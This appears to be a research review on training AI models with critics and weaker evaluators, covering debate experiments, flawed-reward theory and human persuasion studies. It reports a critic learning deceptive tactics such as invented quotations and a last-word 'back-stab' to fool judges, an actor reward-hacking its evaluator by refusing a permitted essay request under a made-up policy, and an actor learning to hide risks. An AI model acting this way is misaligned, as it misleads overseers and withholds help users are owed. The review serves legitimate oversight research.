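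In a later round, evidence from the AI brought the combined accuracy of human and AI raters to 91.3%. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part. When the researchers tested experienced raters, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences. Help that included the AI's verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate than they were without help. A bonus for accuracy, equal to a rater's hourly pay, did not reduce over-reliance. Jain and colleagues conclude that designers must keep adapting the help as people and models improve.

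Experts can also doubt an AI judgement without changing their own. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some outputs of an AI system that evaluates teaching videos, then had experts check the outputs. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct outputs. They revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases with planted errors and 17% of cases with correct output. A valid critique therefore brings the critic no extra reward if the evaluator agrees with it but leaves the score unchanged.

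A shared critique could also make different evaluators repeat the same mistake. In a trial reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique and gave ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to establish that the critique narrowed the spread. If it did, adding more evaluators would do little to correct for a misleading critique, because their errors would not cancel out.

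### Datasets with known flaws

To tell a correct critique from one that is merely convincing, researchers need to know where the real flaw is. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets for this purpose.

| Dataset | Material | Record of the flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | GPT-4 answers to difficult medical exam questions | Clinicians describe the errors |
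| GPQA Diamond Plus | Correct and flawed solutions to advanced science questions | Experts mark the first wrong step |
| Modified TheoremQA | Correct and flawed solutions in mathematics, science and finance | Researchers check the location of an inserted error |
| Python650 | Programs, with arguments for and against their correctness | Programmers explain what is wrong with the arguments |
| CELS | Arguments about law, surgery and Lojban | Experts assess every sentence |

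These records allow two separate scores, one for recognising that a solution is flawed and one for naming the right flaw. The difference matters because an argument can reach the correct verdict for a bad reason, as the miscalculated critique of the random-walk program did. The extended version of *FindTheFlaws* (2025) reports that programmers found problems in 323 of 648 GPT-4 arguments that correctly judged whether a program worked. On a set of arguments with the right verdict but faulty reasoning, even the best model tested identified the recorded error only 40% of the time, and human experts did so 26% of the time.

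The models' lead over experts varied by subject. On the medical questions, the best model named the recorded flaw in 80% of cases and a single clinician in 34%, but on Lojban the best model and the expert both scored about 87%. These scores are somewhat uncertain because a Claude model judged whether two descriptions referred to the same error. Many of the flaws were also inserted on purpose, so they may differ from those an actor would learn to hide during training.

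Kim and colleagues turned their experts' assessments of scientific reviews into PeerReview Bench, which automatically scores AI reviewers by the same standards of correctness, significance and evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 50.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 41.4% on F1, which combines precision and recall.

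## What if the critic can argue persuasively against good actions?

Most of the critics in these experiments learned from human examples or from ratings of their critiques, or had no special training. A critic whose reward is 1 − J(a,c) has a different incentive. If the action is bad, the critic can get a high reward by explaining the flaw, but if the action is good, an honest critique gets little reward and a spurious one that convinces the evaluator gets the most.

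In the hospital example, a critic that honestly complains about plan A's two extra weeks lowers approval to 0.7 and earns 0.3. If it instead falsely persuades the evaluator that plan A will lose patient records, and approval falls to 0.15, the critic earns 0.85. That is more than the 0.8 it earned for exposing the real deletion step in plan B.

### Counting true and false successes

Suppose an actor produces 1,000 actions, of which 100 are bad, and the critic argues against all 1,000. It convinces the evaluator to reject 90 of the bad actions, but also 360 of the 900 good ones.

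| | Evaluator rejects | Evaluator approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good actions | 360 | 540 | 900 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

The critic succeeds 450 times, but the action is actually bad in only 90 of those cases (20%). The critic succeeds more often against bad actions (90%) than against good ones (40%), but there are nine times as many good actions. The share of successful critiques that are valid may be even lower, because a critic can also defeat a bad action with a spurious critique, as in the miscalculation about the random-walk program.

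The developer therefore learns fairly little from a rejection, which raises the probability that an action is bad from 10% to 20%. An approval is more informative, since only 10 of the 550 approved actions, or 1.8%, are bad.

If every success earns the same reward, 80% of the critic's reward for successes in this example comes from attacks on good actions. That reward reinforces habits that work against almost any action and require no understanding of it, such as using emphatic language or demanding more detail. The problem grows as the actor improves. If only 20 of the 1,000 actions are bad and the critic's success rates stay the same, it has 18 true successes and 392 false ones, so only about 4% of its successes are true.

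### When both hospital plans look bad

A persuasive critic doesn't necessarily make the actor choose worse plans. The outcome depends on how far approval falls for each plan.

| | Plan A (good) | Plan B (flawed) | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original critiques | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Persuasive critiques, same order | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Persuasive critiques, order reversed | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.05 |

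In the second row, the evaluator usually rejects both plans. A still earns more on average, but noise can hide its lead. Suppose the reward is the average of eight yes-or-no votes, as in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues. If the votes are independent and each is a yes with probability q, the standard error of the average is √(q(1 − q)/8), or roughly 0.12 for either plan. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.16, more than three times A's lead. In a single comparison, A gets more yes votes 46% of the time and B does 24% of the time. The remaining 30% are ties, which give the actor no reason to prefer either plan.

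Training can average out this noise, but only over far more attempts. For A's lead to be twice its standard error, the evaluator would have to vote about 350 times on each plan, compared with six times with the original critiques. Even 350 votes may be too few if they share the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, cites a finding that nine leading AI judges together provide only about two votes' worth of independent information.

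The formal guarantee also becomes much weaker. The second row still satisfies both conditions, with α = 0.10 and β = 0.15, but the gap between them is only 0.05. An actor whose average reward is 0.05 below the maximum could therefore propose plan B every time, compared with at most 10% of the time under the original gap of 0.5.

In the third row, the order is reversed, so even the weaker condition fails and training favours the bad plan. This could happen if good plans give a critic more to attack. Plan A might include a period when both computer systems run together, a check of the copied records, and a fallback if the check fails. A critic could present each step as a source of delay or confusion. Plan B is shorter, so the critic has less to attack. More training would then make the actor more likely to choose B.

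### A critic that learned to win with spurious critiques

Wells, Velja and colleagues observed a critic learning this kind of behaviour (*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, 2026). They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, as both actor and critic on problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics questions. The main evaluator was Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller and weaker model from Meta. In other runs, the Qwen model was also the evaluator.

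They tested two forms of the game. In the shorter one, the actor proposed a solution, the critic attacked it, and the evaluator gave a verdict. In the longer one, the actor replied to the critique and the critic then made a final statement. The actor and the critic reasoned privately before their first statements, and each piece of text could contain at most 768 tokens (word fragments).

The researchers compared these games with two ways of training the actor alone. In the first, called consultancy, the evaluator saw only the actor's defence of its own solution. They expected this to give the worst results, because a weak evaluator would struggle to tell which solutions were right and the actor might learn to exploit the evaluator's biases. In the second, which they expected to give the best results, an answer key supplied the reward. They measured success by the share of correct answers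 on problems not used in training.

That share rose in every condition. With the Llama evaluator, both games gave better results than consultancy but worse than the answer key, as the researchers had predicted. With the Qwen evaluator, the conditions were hard to tell apart. That evaluator could classify solutions almost perfectly from the start, so a critic could add little.

In the longer game with the Llama evaluator, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the evaluator rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened with the Qwen evaluator, but more slowly and less severely. The actor's accuracy kept rising even as correct solutions became more likely to lose.

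When Wells and colleagues read the transcripts, they found that the critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. It repeatedly called solutions incomplete, saying for example that one "fails to meet the standard of a complete proof". In the longer game, it also learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct and then condemn it in its final statement, which the researchers call a back-stab strategy. The actor had already used its only reply on a critique that found nothing wrong, so it could not answer the attack.

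Some of these complaints may have been true. Wells and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, so a critic could accurately call a correct solution's proof incomplete and still cause a false rejection. They suggest that changing the instructions about what the evaluator should decide might reduce the problem.

They give two main causes. The critic always gains by persuading the evaluator that a solution is wrong, with no reward for honesty, and it speaks last in both games. They consider these flaws in the rules of the game and expect similar behaviour with other models and tasks. The slower decline with the stronger evaluator fits this explanation, since a better evaluator would resist spurious critiques for longer, but the critic would still have an incentive to write them.

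The evidence for the actor's improvement is preliminary. The published curves come from a single random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. The researchers say other runs agreed, but they had not yet done a larger analysis. They were also hoping for a positive result and spent more effort improving the instructions for the games than those for consultancy. They did not test an untrained critic, so they cannot say how much the critic's training contributed. They also did not test how much the results depended on telling the models to seek the truth. They decline to claim that one method is better than another. A run of 100 steps cost about $250, so repeating the comparison with more seeds would be affordable.

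Kenton and colleagues also criticise the choice of task. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues artificially weakened it with a 768-token limit. An actor that improves under such a limit may be learning to use its existing ability in fewer tokens. This is a good reason to be cautious about the accuracy gains, but a weaker reason to dismiss the spurious critiques, because Kenton and colleagues saw similar ones on harder problems and without this limit.

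### The reward overrides the instructions

In one of those experiments, Kenton and colleagues weakened their evaluator by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mainly on bluffs, which easily swayed the evaluator. The critic routinely invented quotations from the actor's solution or falsely claimed that the actor had misread the question, and it put these claims in bold or capital letters. With the standard evaluator, the critic more often pointed to steps the actor really had skipped or raised minor ambiguities in the question. Even then, the researchers had to limit the length of critiques, because in early tests without a limit the critic won on almost every problem.

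The critic told to confirm correct solutions ended up nitpicking in the same way as one told to present the strongest evidence against every solution. Early in training, the first critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. The instruction to be honest therefore did little to prevent nitpicking once conceding reduced the critic's reward.

Critics that have not been trained for conviction tend to make the opposite mistake of endorsing wrong answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let critics either agree or disagree with an answer. For every pair of models they tested, the critic endorsed wrong answers more often than it invented objections to correct ones, though the difference was small for one weak pair. These endorsements made up 7% to 20% of cases. The tasks and models differ from those in the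 training experiments, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the habit of attacking correct answers comes largely from the reward. The reward may also have little benefit, since Arcadia Alignment found that selecting the most damaging critiques made the actor essentially no more accurate than using unselected ones.

### The advantage of speaking last

Speaking last can help the critic even if its arguments are no better than the actor's. In *Debatrix* (2024), researchers asked GPT-4 to judge competitive debates between four teams, with two speaking in each half. GPT-4 always chose a team from the second half, usually the one that spoke last. The researchers suspect that when arguments are similarly strong, the last speaker seems more convincing because it can refute the others without being refuted. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*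 (2024) also found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to favour the side that spoke last.

These are old models, and newer ones may judge differently. But the back-stab strategy can work even on an evaluator with no general preference for the last speaker, as long as the evaluator believes a new accusation that the actor has had no chance to answer. Letting the actor reply to the critic's last statement would remove that opportunity, but it would give the last word to the actor, which also has a reason to mislead. Wells and colleagues propose having both sides make their final statements at the same time, so that neither can reply to the other, or penalizing the critic when the actor shows a critique to be spurious.

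### Persuasion also works on people

Using human evaluators doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how rhetoric affects people's verdicts in debates about detective stories. Two language models argued over which of two suspects was the real culprit. Both models had the same evidence from the story and were told not to invent facts.

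The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals to exploit a particular bias, and left the other side's speeches unchanged. Some versions added an extra supporting reason to make the case longer, and others used professional-sounding jargon. Others contained logical fallacies or moved earlier information so that it would anchor the reader's judgement. For each story and each type of rhetoric, they rewrote the side accusing the culprit in some debates and the side accusing the innocent suspect in others.

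The final analysis covered 369 people, each of whom judged one debate and could earn a bonus for naming the real culprit. On average, the manipulation shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimated shifts for individual types of rhetoric ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own, so the experiment supports an overall effect without establishing which types work.

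It is hard to predict from this study how large the effect would be in training. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction, so the sample favored persuasive arguments. But the debaters were not trained on human verdicts, and a critic trained on thousands of them could discover tactics that work better than the four types the researchers chose.

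The result also concerns persuasion in general, but the actor's training depends on how persuasion affects approval of good actions compared with bad ones. If rhetoric lowered approval of plans A and B by 8.6 points each, A would still rank higher. B would overtake A only if the critic could lower A's approval more than B's, by a margin larger than A's original lead.

### Do false rejections matter if only the actor is deployed?

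Wells and colleagues raise a possible defence of rewarded critiques in light of their own results. A developer can discard the critic after training, so perhaps a dishonest critic and a misled evaluator are acceptable as long as the actor improves.

The defence has a sound basis in how these algorithms learn. In the experiments by Wells and colleagues, the game ran eight times on each question, and the algorithm subtracted the actor's average reward on that question from each of its eight rewards, so the actor learned only from the differences. Suppose harsh language lowers approval of a good plan from 0.70 to 0.55 and of a worse one from 0.20 to 0.05. The evaluator now rejects the good plan more often, but the good plan still leads by 0.5, so the actor learns the same lesson. This would explain how accuracy could rise in their experiment while the evaluator rejected more correct solutions.

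Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, make the argument precise for rewards of 0 or 1. Let g be the probability that the evaluator approves a good action, and let b be the probability that it approves a bad one. Their analysis depends on the difference g − b. If p is the probability that the actor produces a bad action, then in their simplest model p changes over time at the rate

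dp/dt = −η × (g − b)/σ × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. If g is greater than b, the actor produces fewer and fewer bad actions. If the two are equal, it has no consistent direction in which to improve, and if g is smaller than b, it gets worse. Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small Qwen model to write Python programs and deliberately corrupting the rewards. Accuracy rose when g − b was positive and fell when it was negative.

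For the 1,000 actions, g is 540/900, or 0.6, and b is 10/100, or 0.1. The difference is 0.5, so this theory predicts that the actor will improve even though 80% of the critic's successes are false. That percentage is high largely because few of the actions are bad, whereas the actor's progress depends on how the evaluator treats each kind of action. Critiques can therefore be a poor source of information for a reader and still provide a useful training signal.

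The same formula shows how persuasive critiques slow training on the hospital plans. Suppose the actor proposes A and B equally often and receives one vote on each attempt. With the original critiques, (g − b)/σ is about 1.0. If persuasive critiques leave approval at 0.15 for A and 0.10 for B, the ratio is about 0.15, so the actor initially learns about one seventh as fast. If approval is instead 0.10 for A and 0.15 for B, the ratio is negative and the actor learns to propose B more often. Discarding the critic afterwards does not help, because the actor has already learned to propose the bad plan.

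The difference g − b can also shrink during training. Rad and colleagues note that their formula gives only the direction of learning at a given moment, because both rates may change. In the example with 1,000 actions, suppose the critic learns to defeat good actions as often as it already defeats bad ones, 90% of the time. Both approval rates are then 0.1, and the actor stops improving. Rising accuracy early in training doesn't rule this out later.

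### What the actor learns to avoid

A persuasive critic may find some good actions much easier to attack than others, a difference the simple theory leaves out. Suppose the actor can present plan A, a good plan, in a full version that lists the risks and explains how staff will handle them, or in a short version that omits the risks. The critic can quote the listed risks as objections, so approval falls to 0.15 for the full version but only to 0.40 for the short one. Plan B, a bad plan, still gets less than either, at 0.10, but the actor learns to stop disclosing risks. Once deployed, it would propose a sound plan but give hospital staff less of the information they need to carry it out.

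Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this kind of adaptation in a much simpler setting in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small models on arithmetic problems with a checker altered to reject certain correct answers. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language-detection program. Both models then made progress on the arithmetic, though later than with an accurate checker.

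In that experiment, the models could avoid the false rejections without giving worse answers, so the main effect was delay. If the checker had rejected all correct answers to a whole class of questions, the models could not have done this. Egashira and colleagues point out that a model could not learn from those questions because it would receive no useful signal from them. Similarly, if a critic can always make a certain kind of good plan look dangerous, the actor may never learn to produce such plans.

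Ordinary false rejections can also lower final performance. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes an experiment in which a rule-based checker rejected many correct answers over differences such as formatting. The model trained with this checker scored 51.82, compared with 54.46 when the researchers corrected the false rejections. The survey also cites a test in which an AI checker without an answer key rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest. If critics show a similar pattern, their false rejections will do the most harm on the difficult tasks that developers want critics to help with.

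False acceptances are usually worse than false rejections. Gupta and Joshi compare two conditions from Rad and colleagues in which g − b was 0.3. The model's final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 when rewards were accurate. A developer might therefore tolerate some false rejections in return for a critic that exposes more bad actions. But the errors in this comparison did not depend on how an answer was written, while a trained critic chooses its arguments to suit each action.

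### Costs beyond the actor's accuracy

The defence also applies only if the developer doesn't need the critic after training. Shah and colleagues would also use critics to monitor models after training. At the rates in the example, such a critic would raise 450 alarms for every 1,000 actions, 360 of them false. People who had to check them all might start to ignore the alarms, including the 90 true ones.

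Even during training, false rejections make progress harder to follow. Falling approval could mean that the actor is getting worse or that the critic is becoming more persuasive, and fuzzy tasks have no answer key that developers could use to tell which. Wells and colleagues suggest periodically testing the evaluator on questions with known answers. This would reveal a decline like the one they observed, if the critic behaves the same way on test questions as on fuzzy tasks.

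Finally, the actor may keep what the critic learned even if the developer discards the critic. In the experiments by Wells and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, one model played both roles, so every update that made the critic more effective also changed the model that a developer would deploy as the actor. Kenton and colleagues warn that the two roles may interfere with each other's learning, but separate models would double the memory required. Wells and colleagues left honesty for later work because it is harder to define than a correct answer, so their accuracy results don't show whether a model that earned reward by inventing flaws as a critic also became more willing to mislead people as an actor.

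## When can a weaker evaluator tell a valid critique from a spurious one?

A critic that gains from spurious critiques does less damage if the evaluator can recognize them. But the evaluator is usually the weaker model, so it has to check claims it would not have thought of itself. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky et al., May 2026) measures how well AI evaluators do this on problems with known answers.

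### Five pairs of models

In each pair, the stronger model played both actor and critic, and a weaker model from the same developer was the evaluator. The actor solved a problem, then the critic chose whether to agree or disagree with the solution and explained why. After further speeches from both, the evaluator decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with consultancy, where the evaluator heard only the actor's defence. They did not train the models for these roles or assign either side a position to defend.

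Three pairs worked on 976 programming competition problems. The other two worked on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from example grids, applies it to a new grid, and must get every cell right. On their own, the stronger models solved about 60% to 74% of the problems, and the evaluators solved 13% to 65%.

An evaluator can look accurate by approving almost everything, so the researchers used a measure called macro-F1, which gives both verdicts equal weight. For each verdict, precision is the share of those verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of answers deserving that verdict that receive it. The two combine into

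F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is high only if both are high. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "correct" and the F1 for "incorrect". An evaluator that approved every puzzle answer from Claude Opus 4.6 would be right 60.8% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.378 because it would never identify a wrong answer.

| Actor and critic | Evaluator | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic |
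|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points (not significant) |

In the three pairs that improved, the rate of false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while false rejections hardly changed. This pattern suits training, where false acceptances usually do more harm than false rejections. The extra text alone does not explain the gain. On the programming problems, adding a second model to defend the answer still produced worse results than debate.

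The wording of the evaluator's instructions explains some of the critic's advantage. The original instructions urged the evaluator to be sceptical, which made it reject many more correct programs without catching correspondingly more wrong ones. Under simpler instructions, the larger Qwen pair did better in consultancy, and the critic's advantage shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points but remained statistically significant.

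### What the successful pairs had in common

In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at recognising correct solutions than at producing them, but the critic helped in only three.

Those three differed in how accurate the critic was relative to the evaluator. The researchers scored both the critic's decisions to agree or disagree and the verdicts of an evaluator that had seen only the solution. The critic was clearly more accurate in the pairs that improved. It led by only 0.7 points in the smaller Qwen pair and was slightly behind in the gpt-oss pair. An evaluator has little to gain from the critic's opinion if it already classifies solutions as well as the critic does.

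The evaluators also differed in how often they did their own checking. The researchers reviewed transcripts in which the verdict was right and noted whether the evaluator had worked something out for itself or only summarised what it had read. When a critic took part, the successful evaluators did their own checking in at least 91% of these cases. With gpt-oss, the rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and with the smaller Qwen pair it fell from 67% to 53%. Having a critic seems to have made these evaluators less careful, much as people can rely too heavily on an AI assistant.

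Five pairs are too few to say which of these conditions matters more, because the two pairs that failed one also failed the other. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that both conditions may partly reflect the models' general capability.

### A tree and a missing special case

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by the same researchers, describes a case of each kind. One programming problem involves trees, which are branching structures that start from a single root. Each point in a tree has a subtree, made up of that point and everything below it. Given n points and a number s, the program must build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to s, or report that none exists.

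The actor's program rejected a request only if s was less than n. That test is too weak. The root's subtree always contains all n points, and each of the other n − 1 subtrees contains at least one point, so the total is at least

n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1.

A star, in which every other point hangs directly from the root, reaches this minimum. Without a critic, the evaluator traced the program on the problem's sample inputs and a trivial extra case, and approved it. The critic pointed out the lower bound and gave a failing input. The evaluator then derived the bound itself and traced the program on n = 3 and s = 3. The smallest possible total for three points is 5, but the program's test accepts a total of 3. The evaluator changed its verdict and rejected the program.

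The failure comes from the gpt-oss pair. The actor's program used a formula that was right for n of 1 or more but wrong for n = 0, and the critic identified the error. Checking this took only a few steps. When n is 0, the program's loop never runs, so the variable m keeps its starting value of 1 and the program prints 4. The evaluator instead wrote a table of checks that relied on a special rule for n = 0 that the program did not contain. It dismissed the valid critique with high confidence and approved the incorrect program.

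In both cases the critic had narrowed the question to one small input that the evaluator could trace. Approval of the faulty formula stayed high only because the evaluator made up its check, so the condition that every bad action has a convincing critique can fail even when the evaluator could have checked the critique.

### One critique did as well as a debate

The June 2026 version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* adds competition mathematics and reports each pair's macro-F1 in four formats. In one format the evaluator read only the answer, and in another it read only the answer and the critic's first statement.

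| Task and pair | Answer alone | Answer and one critique | Full consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Gemini | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles, Opus | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Programs, larger Qwen pair | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Programs, gpt-oss | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Programs, smaller Qwen pair | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics, larger Qwen pair | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
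| Mathematics, gpt-oss | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics, smaller Qwen pair | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Removing the later speeches from debate made no measurable difference for the more capable pairs. In the original three successes, the evaluator reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. The experiment measured only verdicts, so it does not show whether these speeches would be useful during training.

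Elasky and colleagues count five successes among the eight rows, because debate beat full consultancy in mathematics for both the larger Qwen pair and gpt-oss. But with gpt-oss, listening to the actor defend its answer made the evaluator worse, and debate only brought it back to its level with the answer alone. For rewarded critiques, the relevant comparison is between approval without a critique, J(a), and approval with one, J(a,c). The first two columns are closest to this comparison, and they show that the critic clearly helped in four of the eight rows.

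Critiques may also work less well in mathematics. In pilot debates, models often reached the right answer through illogical steps, even on olympiad problems too recent for them to have memorised. A valid objection to a step could therefore lead the evaluator to reject a correct answer.

### Objections to the measure and to the friendly critic

A reader who had worked on earlier debate experiments worried that macro-F1 favoured debate over consultancy. Consultancy makes evaluators agree with the actor more often, and lopsided verdicts lower macro-F1 even when they are no worse than guessing. If half the answers are correct, for example, an evaluator that approves half of them at random scores 0.50, and one that approves 90% at random scores about 0.40.

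Elasky and colleagues accepted the point and calculated how much it mattered. In the larger Qwen pair's programming debates, the evaluator approved 79.0% of answers, compared with 86.4% in consultancy. An evaluator that approved answers at random at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about one point, whereas the actual difference was 14 points. They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, the share of correct answers approved minus the share of incorrect answers approved. All five gains they had counted remained significant.

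In the theory of Rad and colleagues, the direction of the actor's learning is set by g − b, which equals Youden's J. Elasky and colleagues report that balanced accuracy rose 14.3 points for the larger Qwen pair on programs. Balanced accuracy equals (1 + J)/2, so g − b rose twice as much, by nearly 29 points. If critiques kept that quality during training, the actor would learn considerably faster.

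The same reader's more serious objection was that a critic free to agree is not an adversary. The reader thought this setup amounted to an ordinary grader with extra machinery. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debates were not adversarial. They had let the critic choose its side to make the comparison with consultancy fair, and they plan to train models in both cooperative and zero-sum versions.

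The freedom to agree matters because an evaluator can do better by agreeing with the critic even if it understands none of the critiques. In the three original successes, the evaluator's macro-F1 came within three points of the critic's, as one would expect if it simply adopted the critic's verdict. The June figures are also consistent with this. On programs, the larger Qwen evaluator's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right but 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of the drop occurs because the critic is more likely to be wrong on hard problems, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the evaluator's behaviour is "rubber stamping". That is hard to reconcile with the high rates of checking they found in the same pair, though those rates cover only correct verdicts.

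A critic whose reward is 1 − J(a,c) has an incentive to attack every answer, so its disagreement is not evidence that an answer is wrong. An evaluator that always accepted its verdicts would reject everything. Such a critic can contribute only through the content of its critiques, and these experiments do not separate the value of that content from the value of the critic's vote.

Another reader noted that critic and evaluator always came from the same model family and might share blind spots. That concern has become more pressing since Queen and Zou retested 50 published findings on 20 models in *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026). AI judges' preference for their own output was one of only three findings that had grown stronger. Seven of the ten findings about models as judges, reviewers and raters had weakened or disappeared, so newer critic-evaluator pairs might also give different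 results from the ones Elasky and colleagues tested.

### Accurate evaluators that training can still fool

None of the solutions or critiques in these experiments came from a model trained to win over the evaluator. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to good evaluators when a model is trained this way. The tasks were everyday chatbot requests with no answer key, such as writing an essay. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9, and these scores were used in place of ground truth.

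The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce these scores. Some gave a score immediately, while others learned from the large model's reasoning and reasoned before scoring. The two kinds were almost equally good on a fixed set of responses. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the large model, a 14-billion-parameter evaluator that did not reason reached 87.8, and an 8-billion-parameter evaluator that reasoned first reached 89.3.

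Evaluators that reasoned and evaluators that did not had very different effects when used as a source of reward. Actors trained against evaluators that did not reason soon earned nearly the maximum reward from them, while the scores the large model gave those actors fell. Bigger evaluators delayed this reward hacking but did not prevent it. Giving an evaluator a list of criteria for each request did not prevent it either. When actors were trained against evaluators that reasoned, the large model's scores for them kept rising, slowly at first and then steeply after about 700 to 1,000 training steps.

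The researchers then read what one of these actors, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had learned to write. Asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, it refused, citing a platform policy. It added a line announcing the end of the response, praised its own refusal, and made up a policy that forbade exactly this request. It did the same in all 100 examples they inspected. The researchers rewrote the large model's instructions several times to describe the trick, but the large model still gave the responses high scores. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, where the small actor beat a baseline model in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

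An evaluator's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore weak evidence that it will stay accurate during training. The same caution applies to the gains that Elasky and colleagues measured. Liu, Yu and colleagues did not use a critic. A critic could have pointed out that the actor had written no essay, but that might not have helped, since explicit warnings about the trick did not.

### Judging research proposals

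On fuzzier tasks, it can be hard to establish what a valid critique is. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from weak ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each proposal. The four scored it separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

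At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, close to a coin toss. After discussion, preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence matched those of researchers outside the discussion 68% of the time, up from 59% before it. But across all levels of confidence, agreement after discussion was only 49%. Exchanging arguments seems to have helped people who ended up sure of their view, sometimes by revealing that one of them had misread the text. This is tentative because the groups are small.

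For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance, and no other model did clearly better than guessing. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points.

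The comparison with people is not quite even, because only the researchers could discuss the proposals. No one measured whether critiques would help, either. Still, if a model that picks the better proposal 60% of the time critiques proposals for a researcher who does so 77% of the time, the researcher would judge less accurately by following the model's overall opinion. The model could help only by finding particular flaws that the researcher can confirm.

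### How much search can human judgement withstand?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a comment on Richard Ngo's essay *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021) that better evaluators may only postpone the problem. He imagines a person rating each sentence an AI writes. He writes that people's ability to recognise good arguments is "only rated to withstand up to a certain intensity of search". Human brains developed among human persuaders. An AI that searches much harder for highly rated sentences will eventually find some that exploit flaws in human judgement, including flaws nobody knows about.

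The statistical part of the argument treats a rating as real quality plus the evaluator's error. Suppose the two are independent and each follows a bell curve centered on zero. If their variances are equal, a sentence rated 3 has an average real quality of 1.5. If the error's variance is ten times as large, a sentence rated 11 has an average real quality of only 1. In this simple case, the highest-rated sentence can still be expected to be better than average. Yudkowsky worries that errors are much larger in some regions of the search space than in others, and that a wider search is more likely to reach the regions with large errors.

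The same argument applies to critics, and it gives a reason to doubt the condition that no good action has a convincing critique. Suppose the persuasiveness of spurious critiques follows a bell curve, and the true critique of the hospital's plan B, about the deleted records, is three standard deviations more persuasive than the average spurious one. The best of 10 spurious critiques is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above average, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9. A critic that considers 10 critiques can therefore make a much more persuasive case against plan B than against the sound plan A, but one that considers 1,000 can find a spurious critique of A that is about as persuasive as the true critique of B.

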